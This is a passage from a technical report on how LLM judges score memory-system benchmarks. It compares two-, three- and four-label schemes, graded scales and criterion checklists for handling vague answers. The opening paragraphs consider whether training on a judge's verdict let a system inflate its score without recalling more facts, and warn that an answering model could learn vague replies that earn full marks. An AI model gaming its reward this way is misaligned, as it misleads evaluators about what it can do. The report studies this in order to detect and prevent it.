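They also trained a version without the verdict term and tested it on 408 LifeBench questions. Its judged accuracy was 59.07%, compared with 61.52% for the full system, but its token F1 was almost identical (69.20 and 69.23). Removing the evidence term lowered accuracy by 1.96 points and F1 by 0.42, and removing the date and detection terms lowered both scores more.

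We would expect this pattern if training on the judge's verdict had taught TIDER to raise its score without recalling more facts, or if the extra correct answers used different words from the references. The difference in accuracy is only ten questions, so it could also be due to chance. The same judge prompt produced both the training reward and the test score, which makes these explanations harder to tell apart.

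Sheng and colleagues had judges from two other model families mark the same 408 answers with the same prompt. Each pair of judges agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa between 0.84 and 0.89, but all three could have been following the same generous instruction.

TIDER limits the risk because it trains only the locator, which can't alter how the answering model writes. If a developer trained the answering model on the same verdicts, it could learn to write vague replies, since these often earn full marks.

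Wang and colleagues trained MemLoc's locator partly with a reward that uses no judge and instead checks whether the locator's answer contains the exact text of the reference answer. If the reference is "a shell necklace", then "a souvenir" and "a necklace made of shells" both get nothing. A list of guesses that includes "a shell necklace" gets full marks, so the rule could favour longer answers. However, the locator's outputs got shorter during training, so there is no sign that it learned to list guesses.

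Neither the judge comparison nor the tests with parts of the reward removed measure whether TIDER's answers became vaguer. Researchers could find out by training two copies of a system, one with the generous judge and one with a judge that requires the specific fact. People who didn't know which copy wrote which answer could then count the correct and vague answers from each copy.

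## Scoring rules that demand the specific fact

A benchmark can stop vague answers from earning points by changing the judge's instructions, the labels it can choose from, the standard it checks the answer against, or the questions themselves. New instructions are the smallest change, because the rest of the benchmark stays the same.

### Naming vagueness as an error

In *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested their memory system, QGMem, on LoCoMo with a judge prompt that doesn't mention topic. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect" with a brief reason. It should accept any answer with the same meaning as the reference, and reject one that contradicts the reference, misses a key entity, event, place, time or relation, is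 "too vague", or contains unsupported information. These rules reject "a souvenir" but accept "a necklace made of shells". LongMemEval's rule about subsets has much the same effect without using the word "vague".

The rule about unsupported information could cause false rejections, because the judge doesn't see the conversation. A judge that took the rule literally would reject the correct reply about Melanie's pets, since the reference doesn't contain their names. It would be safer to reject only additions that conflict with the reference.

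Liu and colleagues repeated the judging ten times, and QGMem's score hardly changed (82.77%, with a standard deviation of 0.13), though repeating the judging can't show whether the judge is lenient. They also used AlignScore, a model that estimates how much of the reference's information an answer covers, and its scores conflicted with the judge's for some systems. LiCoMemory, a graph-based memory system, scored 16.5 points above a plain retrieval baseline with the judge but 7.6 points below it with AlignScore. Either the judge accepted answers that left out details, or AlignScore scored answers too low when their wording differed from the reference. Reading the answers that the judge accepted but AlignScore scored low would be an easy way to look for vague ones.

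*MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It has 789 questions about long conversations that contain images. For questions that require a single fact, the judge is instructed to give no points if the core information is missing or "too vague". Three people agreed on marks for 484 answers of all types. The judge had accepted 29 answers they considered wrong and rejected only two they considered correct. Eleven of the 29 were partial matches on short factual answers, so telling a judge to reject vague answers doesn't ensure that it will.

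Ren and colleagues also had a program mark 12,234 answers with a fixed form, such as a number, a date or a yes. The judge wrongly accepted 5.4% of these answers and wrongly rejected 1.0%. The program counted 37.8% as correct, so the judge accepted about 9% of the incorrect answers (5.4 / 62.2) and rejected about 3% of the correct ones (1.0 / 37.8). Some of the false acceptances may have been correct dates in a format the program didn't recognise. The program couldn't mark free-text answers, where vagueness is most likely.

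The judge was also too lenient towards answers of one to three words, which is the opposite of the length bias in pairwise comparison. This may be because a fragment such as "a necklace" contains nothing that conflicts with the reference. Ren and colleagues corrected the resulting false acceptances for six models in their published scores. Long answers could also benefit from the judge's leniency. Three systems fell out of the top ten when the program's marks replaced the judge's, and all three wrote long justifications that the judge had credited.

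The *MEMLENS* prompt also has a rule against lists of guesses. A response that gives several inconsistent answers gets no credit, and if a system revises its answer, only the last clear one counts.

### A third label for answers that don't commit

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, gave the judge a third choice besides "correct" and "incorrect". Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, define the three labels as follows:

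- **Correct:** the answer fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge.
- **Not attempted:** the answer doesn't fully give the reference, but doesn't contradict it either.

These definitions count "a souvenir" as not attempted, like "I don't know". They count a list that includes a wrong guess as incorrect, as in an example that names the right footballer but adds that another player may also have scored.

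The main score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers among all questions and the correct answers among those attempted. With N questions, A attempts and C correct answers, it simplifies to

F = 2C / (N + A)

A vague answer adds nothing to C or A, so it scores the same as an abstention. Guessing can still raise the score. A guess with probability q of being right adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2q to the numerator, so it raises the expected score whenever q is above F/2. For example, a model with a score of 40% gains on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

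Wei and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest deducting p points for an incorrect answer. A guess is then worth making only if q − p(1 − q) > 0, or q > p / (1 + p). With p = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

They read 300 of the judge's marks, 100 for each label, and disagreed with two. Another of their checks suggests how often the judge rejects correct answers. A person who hadn't seen the references answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge rejected 56 of the answers, 15 of them wrongly. If the 944 it accepted were all correct, it rejected 15 of 959 correct answers, or 1.6%. Seven of the 41 answers it rightly rejected were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for the month and year.

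Later papers kept the three labels but defined them differently. Under the SimpleQA prompt in *Cortex* (2026), an incomplete answer is incorrect, and "not attempted" is only for abstentions and answers too vague to make a factual claim. The two kinds of vague answer therefore get different labels, because "a souvenir" makes a claim and the non-committal reply doesn't. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), an answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and any attempt must be marked correct or incorrect. "A souvenir" doesn't imply a shell necklace, so it is incorrect. "Covers" is riskier, because a list of guesses that includes the necklace arguably covers the reference. Two papers can therefore report very different shares of unattempted questions for the same answers.

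Some replies are hard to place under any of these definitions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the original judge mark each response ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the responses whose marks varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was 7, and the reply was that he had been there for "a very long time" but that the show gives no exact number. This reply is both a coarse answer and an abstention, and the judge was inconsistent about whether it counted as an attempt.

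### Counting attempts separately

Ren and colleagues report attempts separately for memory questions too. Of their 789 questions, 699 have an answer in the conversation and 90 don't. Coverage is the share of the 699 that a system attempts, and per-answer accuracy is the share of those attempts that the judge accepts. Together with the correct refusals on the other 90, they give the overall score:

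overall score ≈ (coverage × per-answer accuracy × 699 + correct refusals) / 789

| Model | Coverage | Per-answer accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.7% | 62.3% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 73.2% | 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 57.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-5.4 was right more often than Qwen3.5-122B when it answered, but it declined 252 answerable questions and Qwen3.5-122B declined 86. From the overall score alone, GPT-5.4 would seem less accurate.

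The separate figures matter even more for memory systems. On a subset of 195 questions, Mem0 scored 31.8% overall and another system, MemAgent-7B, scored 32.8%. But Mem0 correctly declined 77% of the unanswerable questions, while MemAgent-7B declined only 14%. A user would have much more reason to trust an answer from Mem0 when the question might be unanswerable.

Coverage doesn't identify vague answers. A vague answer counts as an attempt, so it lowers per-answer accuracy if the judge rejects it and raises accuracy if the judge wrongly accepts it.

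### Four labels, with credit for one

Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, changed the labels specifically because of vague answers. They argue that a judge choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" tends to accept a vague answer that partly overlaps with the reference. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the reference and the system's answer and chooses one of four labels:

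- **Correct:** the answer clearly matches the core fact. Paraphrases, other date formats and extra details that don't conflict are fine.
- **Partially correct:** the answer is relevant but incomplete.
- **Incorrect:** the answer is wrong, unrelated or contradictory.
- **Insufficient:** the answer is too vague, evasive or impossible to verify.

Only the first label earns a point. The judge also returns a short explanation and a true-or-false field that must agree with the label.

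The extra labels could help because they let the judge withhold the point from an answer that is neither right nor exactly false, such as "a souvenir", without calling it wrong. Only one label earns the point and the other three score zero, so confusing those three with one another doesn't affect the score.

But the prompt is less strict than this description. It tells the judge to be "reasonably generous" and to accept an answer that expresses the same "core fact/topic" as the reference, which brings back the ambiguity in Mem0's prompt. It also lists "insufficient" as a possible label without defining it. A judge could reasonably label "a souvenir" as insufficient, as partially correct, or as incorrect because the core fact is missing. It could also label the answer correct because the topic matches.

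In describing the protocol, Cai and colleagues don't compare it with two-label marking of the same answers, so the benefit of the extra labels is a plausible hypothesis. Their scores only limit how large the benefit could be. On LongMemEval, their system, Threader, got 90.6% under the four labels and Mem0 got 57.2%. Two-label marking could have added at most 9.4 points to Threader's score and 42.8 to Mem0's. Knowing the share of answers given each label would narrow those limits considerably.

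Judges may also not apply the labels reliably. Shi and colleagues' three-label judge disagreed with a person mainly over whether answers were fully or only partly correct, a distinction that changes the score by a whole point in the four-label scheme.

### Criteria taken from the stored facts

A more thorough change is to break each question into yes-or-no criteria for the judge to check, instead of asking whether the whole answer is correct. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark called Memora. A program simulates weeks or months of a user's life and records every fact the user adds, changes or deletes. Language models then turn the events into conversations. Because the program keeps an exact record of what was true at each point, the benchmark can list what a good answer must include and which outdated facts it must leave out.

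The judge receives the answer and one criterion, and returns yes or no, a confidence score and a brief explanation. Three models from different companies (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) vote on each criterion, and the majority decides. The score for a question is

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ · (1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of criteria for that question.

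For example, the question of where Rachel lives now has one criterion of each kind, so λ is 0.5. The answer must say that she lives in the suburbs, and it must not say that she still lives in Chicago.

| Reply | MPA | FAA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In the suburbs." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "In an apartment in Chicago and in the suburbs." | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Somewhere new." | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "In an apartment in Chicago." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

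The vague reply gets nothing, because leaving out Chicago only avoids a penalty. The second reply loses half a point.

The penalty for outdated facts can change a ranking. In the monthly version, MemoryOS and A-Mem scored 112.8 and 112.0 out of 300 for including the required facts, ahead of Nemori at 105.4. After the penalty, Nemori led with 90.0, against 84.4 and 82.5.

Uddin and colleagues also found vague answers from a real memory system. They read 25 wrong answers that the best memory system on reasoning questions had given to those questions, and in every case it had retrieved only some of the necessary facts. For example, when asked about a monthly budget after the user had logged several expenses, it replied that spending was within budget instead of working out how much was left. A criterion that requires the remaining amount catches this error, but a judge asked whether the answer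 addresses the general topic might miss it.

Three people checked the votes on 100 criteria. They agreed with the judges on 96% of the unanimous yes votes, 92% of the unanimous no votes and about 83% of the split votes. The average of 88.3% probably understates agreement on the full benchmark, because half the votes in the sample were split, while most votes in the full benchmark were unanimous.

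The method depends on how specific the criteria are. The answer "a souvenir" would fail the criterion "Does the answer say that the user got a shell necklace?" It might pass "Does the answer mention what the user got?", especially since Uddin and colleagues tell the judges to accept indirect references that convey the same information. A list of guesses that included a shell necklace would satisfy the first criterion, unless another criterion ruled out the wrong items.

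It also requires a lot of judging. The quarterly version has 300 questions and 4,884 criteria, so three judges must return 14,652 verdicts for each system. Benchmarks like LoCoMo have no complete record of the facts, so somebody would have to write the criteria from the conversations, with the same risk of mistakes as in the reference answers.

### When a coarse answer deserves credit

All these rules depend on the reference having the right amount of detail, but sometimes the conversation itself is imprecise. If a speaker says only that something happened in May, "in May" is a complete answer, and a reference of "7 May" would be wrong. LoCoMo's Ferrari reference is a real example of this error.

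The questions and references are the best place to settle this. Wei and colleagues required each SimpleQA question to state the kind of answer it wanted. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two good answers, Chicago and a law firm, so a question had to specify "which city" or "which company". A question about time had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The Hawaii question is harder to make specific, because asking which necklace the user got would give away most of the answer.

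Haas and colleagues later found that some SimpleQA dates were more or less precise than the question required, and corrected them. They also replaced the judge's general rule for numbers, which required an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces one version of the judge's prompt, in which 115k and 124k are correct but 113k is not, which is consistent with a reference of 120k. Under this rule, the tolerance depends on how precisely somebody happened to write the reference. *SimpleQA Verified* instead gives a range for each number, so for a longitude of 33.7738 the judge accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. On the same 1,073 questions, this change raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%.

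The harder case is when a system has only part of the answer. Suppose the conversation gives the date 7 May 2023, but the system has kept only the month and year. With all-or-nothing marking, "in May 2023" gets zero, while a random day in May has a 1 in 31 chance of a full point. This rewards inventing a day, which is worse for the user than an answer that gives only the month and year.

The informativeness formula from Yona and colleagues could be used to give partial credit here. With λ set to 0.69, each coarser level gets half the credit of the level before it, so the full date scores 1, the month 0.5 and the year 0.25. A system that is certain of the month should then name a day only if its confidence in that day is above 50%.

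Partial credit has to exclude trivial answers, or it would reward vagueness again. For example, if the whole conversation took place in 2023, "in 2023" is trivial. Benchmark designers can find such answers by asking the question of a model that hasn't seen the conversation. Any level of detail that model can supply should get no credit.

The result would measure partial knowledge, though, so a benchmark that claims to count recalled facts should publish it as a separate score.

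### The six Hawaii replies under each rule

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a five-point scale that is an example of graded scoring. A complete and accurate answer gets 1, one with substantial useful content but clear deficiencies gets 0.5, one with little useful content gets 0.25, and one with no effective correct answer gets 0. Stating a fact incorrectly is worse than leaving it out.

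The table applies this scale and three of the labelling schemes to the six replies from the start of the report. The marks follow from the written definitions, but a real judge might give different marks.

| Reply | Two labels (QGMem) | Three labels (SimpleQA) | Four labels (Threader) | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: "A shell necklace." | correct | correct | correct | 1 |
| Long and correct | correct | correct | correct | 1 |
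| Coarse: "A souvenir." | incorrect | not attempted | insufficient | 0.25 |
| Non-committal | incorrect | not attempted | insufficient | 0 |
| Specific and wrong: "A shell bracelet." | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | 0 |
| Abstention | incorrect | not attempted | insufficient | 0 |

All three labelling schemes give credit to the same two replies. Adding labels doesn't make the written rule stricter, but it may make the rule easier for a judge to follow, and it gives readers more information about the wrong answers.

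None of the schemes separates vague answers from abstentions. SimpleQA puts both under "not attempted", and Threader's "insufficient" is the closest fit for both. This is a serious gap for memory systems, where a vague answer can hide a missing fact. A fifth label for abstentions would separate the two, and it should be easy to apply because most abstentions are explicit.

Only the five-point scale gives any credit for the answer "a souvenir". It gives 0.25 points, which is less than the 0.63 that vague answers averaged in the LoCoMo audit but more than an abstention gets.

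### What strictness costs

A stricter judge will probably reject more correct answers that use unexpected words. The judge in *LazyMem* rejected almost 12% of correct LoCoMo answers. The rates were lower for SimpleQA (about 1.6%) and in the *MEMLENS* program check (3%), which suggests that a strict judge can reject few correct answers, at least when the references are short and precise.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many answers are vague. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 700 were correct and 40 were vague, and the judge accepted 25 of the vague ones. A prompt that eliminated those 25 errors would make the judge less accurate overall if it also made the judge reject more than 25 additional correct answers, or 3.6% of the 700.

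False rejections can also distort a ranking if they fall more heavily on one system. Suppose two systems each get 70 of 100 questions right, but one gives calendar dates and the other gives relative dates such as "last week". If a strict judge rejects 2% of the first system's correct answers and 12% of the second's, they score 68.6 and 61.6, a seven-point gap.

To measure the trade-off, researchers would have to grade the same answers with a lenient prompt and a strict one, then have people decide which grades were right.

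A benchmark can show the trade-off by publishing, next to its scores, how often the judge accepts planted vague answers and how often it rejects correct paraphrases. Readers also need the full judge prompt, the exact judge model, and the level of detail each question requires. For each system, the benchmark should report the share of answers that were correct, partly correct, vague, specific but wrong, or abstentions. If it also publishes the individual answers and marks, anyone who prefers a different rule can apply it without running the systems again.
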